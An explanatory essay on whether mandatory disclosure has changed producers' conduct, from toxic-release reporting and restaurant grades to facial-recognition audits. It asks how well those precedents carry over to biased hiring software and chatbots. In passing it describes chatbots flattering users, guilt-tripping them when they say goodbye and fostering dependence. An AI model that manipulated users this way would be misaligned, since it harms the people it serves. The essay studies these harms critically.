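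The figures are also limited because the incident databases contain few harms that nobody noticed. An AI model did most of the labelling, though it agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The figures leave out companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. When a company did not disclose a risk, the study could not establish whether the risk would have cost it nothing or the company had concealed a real cost.

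Allmendinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. Governments could require impact materiality, as the EU's sustainability rules do for some large companies, although none of the ten topics in those rules specifically addresses AI. Or regulators could make the harm expensive. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, including some kinds of manipulation. For the company with the $5 million chatbot, that would be as much as $7 billion, enough to matter to its investors. But fines work only if a regulator can discover the manipulation, and the company's filings will not help it do so.

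## Whether disclosure changed what producers did

Investors reacted when the EPA first published the Toxics Release Inventory in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995), an event study, estimated how the shares of companies in the inventory would normally have moved with the market that day and treated the rest of the movement as the effect of the news. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value, which would be about 0.1 per cent for a company worth $4 billion. By contrast, investors have little reason to care about a chatbot that costs its users $5 million.

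Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen furthest later reduced their emissions more than other firms in the same industries. Comparing firms within an industry helps to rule out causes that affected all of them, such as a recession or a cleaner process, but it does not explain why the firms responded. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, pointed to studies suggesting that share prices fall after bad environmental news because investors expect fines and clean-up bills, and that damage to a company's reputation adds no further loss. If so, publishing emissions figures puts pressure on a company mainly where someone can make it pay those fines and bills.

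Supporters of the inventory often cite the national total of reported releases, which fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 2005, according to the law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*. But no national record of releases existed before the inventory, and covered plants across the country started reporting at the same time, so nobody can compare them with similar plants that kept their releases private. Congress also tightened the air-pollution laws in 1990, which would have reduced some releases anyway.

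### When the figures fall and the harm does not

Disclosure can change what producers count as well as what they do. Suppose a plant cleans its machinery with 10,500 pounds of a listed solvent one year and 9,900 pounds, just below the reporting threshold, the next. If all of the solvent evaporates, the plant's reported releases fall from 10,500 pounds to zero, while its actual releases fall by only 600 pounds.

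Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that non-reporting caused by such thresholds could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Researchers who sorted plants into four equal groups from cleanest to dirtiest without allowing for the thresholds could also put a plant in the wrong group up to 45 per cent of the time.

*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* goes further and attributes the apparent reductions largely to "paper changes". It cites research showing that companies passed their waste to other firms, and early checks that found releases up to 2.5 times the reported amount. Its conclusion seems too strong. If thresholds explain at most 40 per cent of the decline in Massachusetts, cleaner production may explain some of the rest.

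AI developers could even more easily report an improvement that exists only on paper. Suppose a law makes them publish how many conversations show unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, and one developer has 1,500 such conversations each year. In the first year, its detection software catches 90 per cent of them, so the developer reports 1,350. It then sets the software to flag only the clearer cases. The next year the software catches 60 per cent, and the developer reports 900. The published figure has fallen by a third, although the chatbot treats people exactly as before. An outsider could discover this by running the old software on the new logs, provided the developer had kept both.

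### Reports on drinking water

Congress created a better test of disclosure in 1996, when it required community water suppliers to report to their customers every year on contaminants and broken standards. How suppliers had to share the report depended on their size. Those with up to 500 customers only had to provide it on request. Larger suppliers had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it to them, and those with at least 100,000 also had to put it online. Researchers could compare suppliers that had different duties in the same year.

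*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that requiring suppliers to mail reports to customers reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the question to 46,900 suppliers nationwide. They matched each supplier with more than 500 customers to a smaller one in the same region, with the same type of ownership and water source and a similar record of violations. After the duty to publish began, health violations fell by 0.023 a year per larger supplier and rose by about 0.016 per matched smaller one. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same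 path without the duty. On that assumption, the duty prevented 0.039 violations a year per larger supplier, the sum of the two changes, or 33 per cent of the larger suppliers' average of 0.119. To check whether the groups were already on different paths, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the law had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, and found no effect in any of those years. The effect of the actual law lasted for all four years they studied after it began.

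The effect was no longer detectable in another check, which excluded the 4,147 suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and controlled flexibly for size. The large suppliers may account for much of the improvement.

Suppliers also collect their own samples, and earlier research in Massachusetts found that some sampled strategically to avoid recording a violation. Under the bacteria standard of the time, a large supplier broke the rules if more than 5 per cent of its monthly samples tested positive. A supplier with 3 positives in 50 samples, or 6 per cent, could take ten more and, if all were clean, comply at exactly 5 per cent with no change in the water. Baker and colleagues could not test for this nationally because the evidence was in paper files, which had taken a year to collect for Massachusetts alone. They did check whether suppliers had fought bacteria by adding more disinfectant,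 which can create carcinogenic by-products. They found no increase in by-product violations, though these were rare and the rules did not yet cover some of the chemicals.

Baker and colleagues think the improvement most likely came from operators paying more attention and improving their procedures. The operators already knew about their violations, because they had been reporting them to regulators for years. Pressure from customers probably does not explain the improvement, since households cannot choose another water company and drink only about 3 per cent of the water they buy. The effect also did not consistently depend on customers' income, race, education or politics, and the evidence that mailing the report added anything was mixed. A duty to publish bias results might likewise make an AI developer take more care, even if few people read them. But the water reports listed breaches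 of enforceable limits, whereas no law limits how often a chatbot may flatter someone.

### Restaurant grades and illness

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had scored the same restaurants for years, but the restaurants had not displayed grades.

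The restaurant hygiene grades came into use in January 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that they raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score before the grades, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous, not because kitchens were cleaner, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They found that the grades had reduced these by 20 per cent. Later research cited by the Transparency Policy Project did find grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

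That result became a standard example of successful disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and that people cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the policy debates the researchers identified. The researchers had themselves wanted to build on the result in a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle.

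The original study covered hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to 26 years and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, and that its main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling when grading began. In 1998 reported salmonella fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When the researchers applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their policies, they found an almost identical "effect" of grading. After they corrected a flaw in the original statistical model and compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, the effect disappeared.

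Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, agreed that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, but said it remained clear compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence of a spillover. But Ho and colleagues' result does not rule out that the grades prevented some illness. They acknowledged in an earlier summary that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. Hospitals in Los Angeles admitted only about 213 people a year with salmonella, so a single outbreak could outweigh any effect of the grades.

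Nobody in this exchange disputed the findings on scores and revenue, and diners seem to respond to clear hygiene information. In San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting inspection scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get another. But as with the Los Angeles scores, fewer warnings are evidence of better inspection results and only indirectly of less illness.

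### Mines and fracking wells

A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so researchers could isolate the effect of putting them in front of investors. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 registered owners and found about 11 per cent fewer safety citations per hour of inspection and 13 per cent fewer injuries. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies sacrificed some output for safety and did not merely change their paperwork.

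Investors reacted to the reports. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company's value fell 0.39 per cent on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners face immediate risk.

The mining reports contain counts of citations and orders, whereas companies usually disclose AI risks to investors as general warnings. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, 12 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72 per cent did in 2025. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began warning of cyberattacks regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became a poorer guide to which companies would suffer one. Similarly, if every company says its AI might be biased, an investor cannot use the warning to tell a careful developer from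 a careless one.

A newer study looked at fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. American states began at different times to require companies to disclose their wells and the chemicals they used, so researchers could compare states with and without the rules. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, a 2023 working paper, Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon measured salts in surface water that are characteristic of fracking, because companies cannot lower those readings by changing how they report. The water improved after the rules took effect, and companies had fewer spills and used fewer toxic chemicals.

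### Naming companies in an AI audit

The best-known test of whether an AI audit changed products concerns software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. For *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but about 21 to 35 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

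In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not named. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
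| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit updated their products within months of its publication, and each then did better than Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not tested. The improvements were large and came soon after publication, which is good evidence that the audit had an effect. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Without earlier results for those two, we can't tell whether they also improved over the same period from a worse start. With only three companies in one group and two in the other, differences between the firms could also explain part of the gap.

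The companies knew how the auditors had tested them, so they could concentrate on that test. IBM announced that its error rate had fallen nearly tenfold in a test on its own photographs, but the repeat audit found that it had only halved. Getting better at this one task also did not make facial software fair in general. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, reported on 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some racial groups as for others.

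Amazon disputed the audit findings about its facial recognition software. In June 2020 it suspended police use of the software, and IBM left the general facial recognition business. Both companies announced these decisions during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it is unclear how much the audits contributed.

Researchers rarely retest a product after an audit, but some have retested Facebook's advertising system. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job and housing adverts and showed that Facebook's software skewed their audiences by race and sex, even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience. The federal government brought a housing discrimination case, and in 2022 Meta agreed to build a system that would bring the audience who saw a housing advert closer to the audience eligible to see it.

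The disclosure and the lawsuit changed Meta's product, but did not necessarily help the people who had been missing out. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, published by Basileal Imana and colleagues in 2025, found that the new system reduced the skew but made it more expensive to reach each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement also let Meta close a gap by showing an advert less often to the favoured group. If 600 men and 400 women would have seen an advert for a flat, cutting the men to 400 would remove the disparity without telling one more woman about the flat. The settlement also counted how many times an advert was seen, rather than how many different people saw it.

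### Which conditions hold for AI

Disclosure seems to have worked best where outsiders could compare the figures, somebody who saw them could act, and the producer stood to lose something from a bad figure. Drinking water is a partial exception because customers could do little, although suppliers had legal limits to meet. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* similarly finds that disclosure laws show the most promise when they work through legal consequences rather than persuasion or markets. Cohen warns against expecting one programme's success to carry over to another without knowing how the first worked.

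Comparable figures can influence producers directly. Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they closely watched competitors' disclosures to see how their own companies ranked. Regulators could create a similar ranking for bias by running the same matched CVs through every major hiring product, much as Buolamwini and Gebru used the same photographs for every company. The selection ratios that New York employers publish are less useful for this because each employer attracts different applicants. The city's rules also let auditors leave out a racial group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which can hide a disparity just as the inventory's thresholds can hide a release.

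Narrow forms of manipulation can be compared, such as how often a companion app responds to a goodbye with guilt. A single score for manipulation would depend heavily on who defined it. Even a good narrow measure might push developers towards tactics it does not cover, such as promising users a surprise tomorrow instead of making them feel guilty about leaving.

Job applicants cannot choose which software scores them, but employers can, and they risk discrimination claims if they choose badly. A public ranking of hiring products would therefore reach people who can act on it and have a reason to. Chatbot users can switch products more easily than households can switch water companies, but those who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may not want to. Parents and schools could act for children if they hear about problems in time. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public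 notification can help prevent millions* reports on research by Marcus in North Carolina. Bottled-water sales there rose by 40 per cent when suppliers told households about less severe violations within a day, but later notices had no effect on sales. A yearly report on a chatbot would come out long after most of the conversations it described.

Penalties are also easier to find for bias than for manipulation. Discrimination law already applies to hiring, though it gives employers a reason to hide bad audits as well as to fix the software. In the United States, penalties for manipulating adults depend largely on lawsuits still under way. *Whose Risks Count?* gives three examples of companies that changed an AI product after an incident. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a 2023 accident, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months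 after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. All three acted under pressure from regulators, courts or the press, and their disclosures to investors had little influence.

Researchers could learn more from the next AI disclosure law if it took effect in stages, as they could from the size rules for water suppliers. Under California's companion chatbot law as passed, all operators will start yearly reports on referrals to crisis services in July 2027. With no earlier reports or exempt operators to compare against, the reports' effect will be as hard to isolate as that of the Toxics Release Inventory has been. Outsiders could partly solve this by running the same test conversations on each app before and after the reports begin, and on similar apps that operate only outside California.

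## How far the comparison with AI holds

Until a staged law produces that kind of evidence, the best guide is past disputes over AI. Pi and colleagues compared 43 of them, including those over British exam grades and Amazon's monitoring of warehouse staff in France. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results, and added cases from the news and two academic collections. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates. They kept those in which people took concrete action and made a specific demand, and stopped adding cases when new ones showed nothing more about how such disputes unfold. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these after finding more sources.

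### Familiar resistance

The institutions in these disputes responded in six ways, and each has a counterpart in the earlier campaigns.

| Response | In a dispute over AI | In an earlier dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said employers made the hiring decisions | W. R. Grace settled over Woburn's water without admitting responsibility |
| Deny or play down the harm | The robotaxi firm Cruise at first left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian | SmithKline Beecham filed some suicidal behaviour under milder terms |
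| Restrict who can complain, or where | The face-recognition firm Clearview said an Illinois privacy law did not reach a New York company | Louisiana threatened to fine groups that shared air readings |
| Defend the product | Arkansas officials called their formula for home-care hours more objective than human judgement | Gerber said it tested every product for more than 500 contaminants |
| Keep the evidence secret | Idaho called its benefits formula a trade secret | Tobacco companies claimed legal privilege over their files |
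| Concede little, or slowly | Amazon appealed against a French fine and carried on with the monitoring | Beech-Nut put its test results behind codes of up to 28 digits |

Pi and colleagues also identified five factors that affected the outcome: whether people could trace a tangible harm to whoever caused it, how strong and visible their coalition was, how much the institution would lose by changing, whether anyone could enforce a ruling, and how the challengers framed the problem. In 2020, for example, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of grades in A-levels, the exams many British students take at 18. Students could see their own grades and knew who had issued them, and the government, which could readily use teachers' assessments instead, reversed the decision within days. Google employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government,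 also attracted plenty of publicity, but the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services, and the protest did not change that.

Harms spread across many people or several organisations were harder to contest. The main example is Mobley's case, in which the alleged discrimination involved thousands of applicants and many employers. One unresolved lawsuit is weak evidence for a general pattern, since cases with a single obvious opponent can also drag on. For example, Idaho, the defendant in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, had still not fully carried out its 2017 settlement by 2026.

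A Dutch case suggests that the difficulty of tracing a harm to whoever is responsible is a bigger obstacle than the number of victims. The tax authority used an algorithm that treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk, and wrongly told families to repay childcare benefits. The harm was widespread, but each family had a demand for money from one authority, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm has no such document, and the developer and the employer can blame each other.

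### What publicised cases cannot show

Pi and colleagues chose their cases for variety and detail, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often challenges to AI succeed. It also gives a misleading picture of secrecy. Their coding lists secrecy among the institution's responses in 16 of the 43 disputes. The institution abandoned a system or plan in 8 of those 16, but in only 8 of the other 27. When secrecy works, there is no dispute for researchers to find. That explains the difference better than the idea that keeping secrets makes an institution more likely to back down.

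The sample also mixes public and private opponents. At least a third of the disputes were with public bodies, which in many countries owe people an explanation for their decisions. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to frame their complaints around due process and other procedural rights, and cite Idaho's benefit claimants and a group of Houston teachers who won favourable settlements from public authorities that way. Someone manipulated by a private company's chatbot would first need a law giving them a comparable right against its developer.

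### The argument from precedent

Miranda Bogen, whose essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, observes that every analogy for AI is also an argument about who should control it. People who compare it with nuclear weapons mostly want arms control run by a few cleared experts, and people who compare it with electricity want investment and light regulation. A comparison with chemicals, drugs and food favours public-health regulators and the people exposed. Set out in full, the argument from those precedents has four premises:

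1. The producer holds the evidence that would settle whether its product does harm.
2. Affected people can make silence cost the producer more than disclosure.
3. Once the producer releases the evidence, outsiders can interpret it.
4. AI is like chemicals, drugs and food in these three respects.

If all four are true, people harmed by AI can force developers to reveal hidden harms.

Even in chemical cases, the company did not always hold the decisive evidence. DuPont's files showed what the company knew at Parkersburg, but no company's files could have settled what made the children of Woburn ill, because nobody had usable measurements of the wells before 1979. AI developers often have a better record of exposure in their logs, but the logs usually end with the system's output and don't show what happened next. An employer using a hiring tool knows whom it hired, and only the user of an app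 knows what they did after closing it.

A producer can also hold evidence of a harm without having noticed it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software treated past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed the problem. A lawyer who asked them for memos admitting to bias would probably have found nothing, but the spending and medical records could have revealed the bias.

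Sometimes the affected person already has the evidence. An Air Canada passenger had the written exchange in which the airline's chatbot gave him the wrong rules on fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. He didn't need the company's files because his complaint was about one wrong answer, but he would have needed them to show that the chatbot often misled passengers.

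### Raising the cost of silence

Public anger can make a company act before anyone has measured a harm. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for children before any of the families' lawsuits had ended. Bogen cites Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, who distinguished hazard (the damage that specialists calculate) from outrage (the public's reaction to it). Outrage doesn't reliably match the size of a harm. An unseen shift of a few points in hiring scores will provoke less outrage than one child's death.

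The campaigns in the earlier sections make the second premise look better supported than it is, because most of them won something. Suppose that 100 communities campaign for disclosure and 20 succeed. If historians write about all 20 successes but only 10 of the 80 failures, a reader will find that two-thirds of known campaigns succeeded, when the true rate is one in five. Correcting for this would require a list of campaigns made before anyone knew how they ended, and nobody seems to have compiled one. One well-documented failure can still show which conditions the successful campaigns relied on, though it cannot establish the success rate.

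### The parents of the "kidney stone babies"

In 2008 Chinese dairy suppliers were adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests. Melamine can form kidney stones in infants. The dairy company Sanlu had known of the contamination since December 2007. On 2 August 2008, six days before the Beijing Olympics, it wrote to the city government of Shijiazhuang, where it was based. The letter, quoted in The National, asked officials to "increase control and co-ordination of the media" while Sanlu recalled its products. The city did nothing with the company's report for more than a month.

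The parents did not force the disclosure that followed. Human Rights Watch (2008) reports that the authorities had banned domestic coverage of food safety during the Olympics, and that the story broke in September only after New Zealand demanded that China go public. A lawyer for the parents' organiser instead credited the disclosure to persistent Chinese reporters.

Most parents could not have discovered the harm by watching their children. *The Melamine Incident* describes a screening of 2,085 children that found stones in 348, only a quarter of whom had symptoms. By December 2008 the health ministry had counted 294,000 affected children and six deaths.

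Zhao Lianhai, whose son had a kidney stone, was a former editor at a publication on food and product safety. He set up a website called Home for the Kidney Stone Babies, where parents across China could exchange information. Zhao said their biggest demand was medical treatment and research into melamine's long-term effects: "We want to know what kinds of lives our children will face" (Front Line Defenders, *Zhao Lianhai*). Like the Merrimack residents who requested a health study, the parents wanted evidence that did not yet exist.

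The government and the dairy companies offered money without consulting the parents. Zhao's lawyer, in a statement in Human Rights in China's *The Zhao Lianhai Case of “Picking Quarrels and Provoking Trouble”* (2010), said the plan paid 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for a death, 30,000 yuan for a serious illness and 2,000 yuan for other cases. JURIST's *China courts to hear tainted milk lawsuits* (2009) reports that 95 per cent of families accepted, which supposedly barred them from suing.

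Families who wanted to sue struggled to get into court. More than 100 lawyers volunteered to advise parents and took over 1,200 calls. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, describes what happened next in *Authorities Pressure Lawyers, Prevent Courts from Handling Milk Cases* (2008). Officials in Henan province told lawyers to report any milk case they took, and at least 24 lawyers removed their names from the volunteer list. A court in Shijiazhuang said a higher court had told it to turn away claims against Sanlu for the time being. According to Zhao's lawyer, the court would not put the refusal in writing, which would have left the parents without a ruling to challenge. Courts began accepting a few cases in March 2009. The South China Morning Post's *Parents beg for cash to aid milk scandal children* reports that the two-year deadline for suing had passed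 by late 2010.

Police detained Zhao in November 2009. A year later a Beijing court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for "provoking quarrels and making trouble". CECC's *Authorities Release Prominent Tainted Milk Activist, Zhao Lianhai, on Medical Parole* (2011) lists the conduct the court cited, including press conferences, demonstrations outside courts and a restaurant meal to mark the scandal's first anniversary. The court also cited his holding up sheets of A4 paper in protest, according to Radio Free Asia's *Milk Activist Sentenced* (2010). It refused to hear the defence's witnesses or see its video evidence. Zhao gave up his appeal, apparently under pressure, and the authorities released him on medical parole that December.

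The next year Zhao and two other parents tried to ask how the dairy industry was running a 1.1 billion yuan fund for the children's medical care. Radio Free Asia's *Milk Dad Refused Compensation* reports that the industry association had said the fund's workings were secret under national security laws. Nobody would meet the parents, and police detained Zhao in a print shop where he was making a poster.

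This campaign had much of what helped the others. The injury was visible on a scan, the source was known, the victims were infants, and the parents were organised and famous. The state agreed that the milk had caused the illness and executed two people for their part in the scandal. But the parents lacked independent courts and the freedom to meet and speak to reporters. This supports a claim by Pi and colleagues that one of these factors cannot replace another, so a strong coalition cannot make up for the lack of an enforceable right. The second premise therefore holds only where someone with power over the producer is willing to listen to the people the producer harmed. An AI developer with users in many countries may face such pressure in only some of them.

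### Making sense of what comes out

The third premise, that outsiders can interpret the evidence, depends on what the producer releases. Kroll and colleagues warn that large amounts of irrelevant or wrong documentation can be worse than none, and that organisations sometimes produce paperwork to look compliant while changing nothing. Bilott had this problem with DuPont's unsorted boxes, but he could read a memo once he had found it. Nobody can read a large model's billions of adjustable numbers like a memo, so a developer could hand over the whole model without helping an applicant understand her score.

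Outsiders can still learn a lot by running the model, or by comparing its outputs with the results for different groups of people. To test for bias, they need the scores, the applicants' ages or other characteristics, and their qualifications, which they can then analyze with ordinary statistics. Manipulation is harder to identify because two honest readers of the same conversation may disagree about whether the chatbot manipulated the user or gave welcome encouragement. The premise is therefore better supported for biased scores than for manipulation.

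A company may fail to act even on evidence it understands well. Kroll and colleagues describe how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. Rates rose, and about two and a half years after that change the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Engineers had also warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Both examples are disasters, and organisations that heed a warning in time rarely become case studies, so the examples do not show how often managers ignore bad news. They do suggest that an AI developer's internal finding needs to reach someone outside the company who can act on it.

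### Changing models

PFAS molecules made in 1980 are the same as those made today, whereas a developer can alter a chatbot overnight. Bogen concedes that small changes can make a model much safer or more dangerous, and that the number of models keeps growing. So a study of one version might be of little use for judging the next.

Food has a milder form of the same problem, since the amount of lead in carrots varies from batch to batch. California's baby-food law therefore requires test results for every batch, and each version of a model could count as a batch. Developers are also well placed to track versions. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools record every change automatically, and that software is easier to trace than many physical products. Companies seldom record the reasons for a change as carefully, so they may know exactly what they changed but not why.

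Kroll and colleagues also argue that constantly changing software can be made dependable. Large internet companies keep their services running through site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. If a service must work 99.9 per cent of the time, for example, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that uses up this "error budget" is expected to delay new features until the service is stable again. A hiring-software company could set a similar limit on the gap between older and younger applicants' scores, and halt updates that pushed the gap above it.

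Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Companies keep to their error budgets because they lose customers when their services are down. A score that disadvantages older applicants does the developer little harm unless a court or regulator intervenes. Rapid change is therefore a good reason to require developers to keep old versions and test new ones, but it does not show that nobody can hold them to account.

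### Protected speech

Character.AI argued in Megan Garcia's lawsuit that its chatbot's replies were protected speech. The judge let her claims go ahead, and the case settled before trial. Bogen accepts that restricting systems that produce text and other content raises questions about free expression that do not arise for industrial chemicals.

The objection is strongest against rules on what a chatbot may tell people. A law against flattery, for example, would restrict a chatbot's replies, and a judge would have to distinguish flattery from sincere praise. Requiring developers to publish how often their chatbots discourage users from logging off would not restrict what the chatbots say, though developers could still object to the requirement.

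A free-speech defence is weaker for hiring software. An employer that rejects applicants because of their age cannot excuse itself by saying it was expressing an opinion of them, and it is hard to see why a score that leads to the same rejection should be treated differently.

### The user's own choices

A solvent harms whoever drinks it, whereas a chatbot's advice has an effect only if somebody follows it, and hiring software only if a recruiter acts on its score. UnitedHealth similarly describes its care-prediction tool as a guide for the people who decide on coverage.

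Producers made this argument long before AI. Kroll and colleagues recount how factory owners and machine designers blamed injured workers for misusing machinery, until designers adopted guards that physically forced workers to use the machines safely. The car industry blamed drivers and roads for crash deaths. In 1965 Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* shifted attention to the design of the car, including what happened to passengers thrown around inside it. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the woman. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, though sometimes that person deserves part of it.

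An experiment can measure a product's effect without settling who is to blame for it. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 100,000 people to a flattering version of a chatbot and another 100,000 to an ordinary one. Over the next month, 300 people in the first group quit their jobs, compared with 200 in the second. Everyone who quit chose to do so, yet the flattering version caused about 100 more resignations. The result would not reveal which 100 people quit because of the chatbot, or whether they were wrong to quit, since a chatbot that gave excellent advice about bad employers might have the same effect. A court would still have to decide whether the flattering version changed people's minds by improper means.

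### People with nothing in common

The Woburn parents met in a hospital and lived near one another. People who get low scores from hiring software may live anywhere, and they have no diagnosis to compare, so many will never suspect they have anything in common.

Affected people can overcome distance more easily than they can discover a harm they don't know about. The melamine parents lived all over China and found one another through websites and text messages. Survivors of fake sexual images made with AI were also scattered, and their campaign with public-interest groups helped bring about the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law. But both groups knew what had happened to them. For people who don't know, an AI developer or deployer has a list of accounts or applications showing who was exposed, which Woburn's water department lacked. The notices in Mobley's case reached thousands of people whom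 a volunteers' website would have been unlikely to reach, because few had any reason to search for one.

### No agreed dose

A laboratory can measure PFAS in parts per trillion, but nobody has an equivalent unit for a chatbot's influence. It could be measured by hours of use, the number of flattering replies or the intimacy of the conversation, but these measures could rank the same users differently.

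For biased hiring software, the number of applications can serve as a rough measure of dose. Suppose each application gives a younger person a 10 per cent chance of an interview and an equally qualified older person an 8 per cent chance. If the results are independent, the chance of getting no interviews after 20 applications is 12 per cent (0.9²⁰) for the younger person and 19 per cent (0.92²⁰) for the older one. The gap between them grows from two percentage points after one application to seven after 20. Bogen thinks policymakers neglect this kind of cumulative harm. But the results may not be independent. If all 20 employers use the same software, a person it scores badly for one job is likely to score badly for the others, and more people will get no interviews at all.

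Chemical regulators also had to act without agreement about the effects of small doses. They could measure how much of a substance people consumed, but they had to estimate its effects from animals given large doses. Suppose 1,000 units of a chemical cause cancer in 10 per cent of rats, and people respond as rats do. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, one unit would cause cancer in one person in 10,000, or 10,000 people in a population of 100 million. But if the chemical is harmless below 10 units, one unit would cause no cancer. Bogen writes that by the early 1980s American agencies were drawing very different conclusions from the same studies because they had made different assumptions like these.

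In 1983 a report from the National Academy of Sciences, known as the Red Book, proposed four steps for assessing risk: identify the hazard, estimate how harm changes with dose, estimate how much people are exposed, and describe the overall risk. It also recommended that agencies keep this scientific work separate from the decision about how much risk to accept. The report made it easier to see which assumption people were arguing about, though it did not settle the science. An AI regulator could use the same steps with a crude measure of dose, such as hours of use, provided it published that assumption and the results under alternative ones.

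Two dangers would remain. One is that, as Nader complained, ever more refined risk assessment could become a permanent excuse for delay. A developer could keep asking for a perfect measure of manipulation indefinitely. The other is that whoever chooses the assumptions can largely determine the conclusion. Since the 1950s, American radiation rules have assumed that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits instead, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity. According to Bogen, the order cited no new evidence. If developers are left to define the dose of a chatbot, they can also choose a threshold that suits them.
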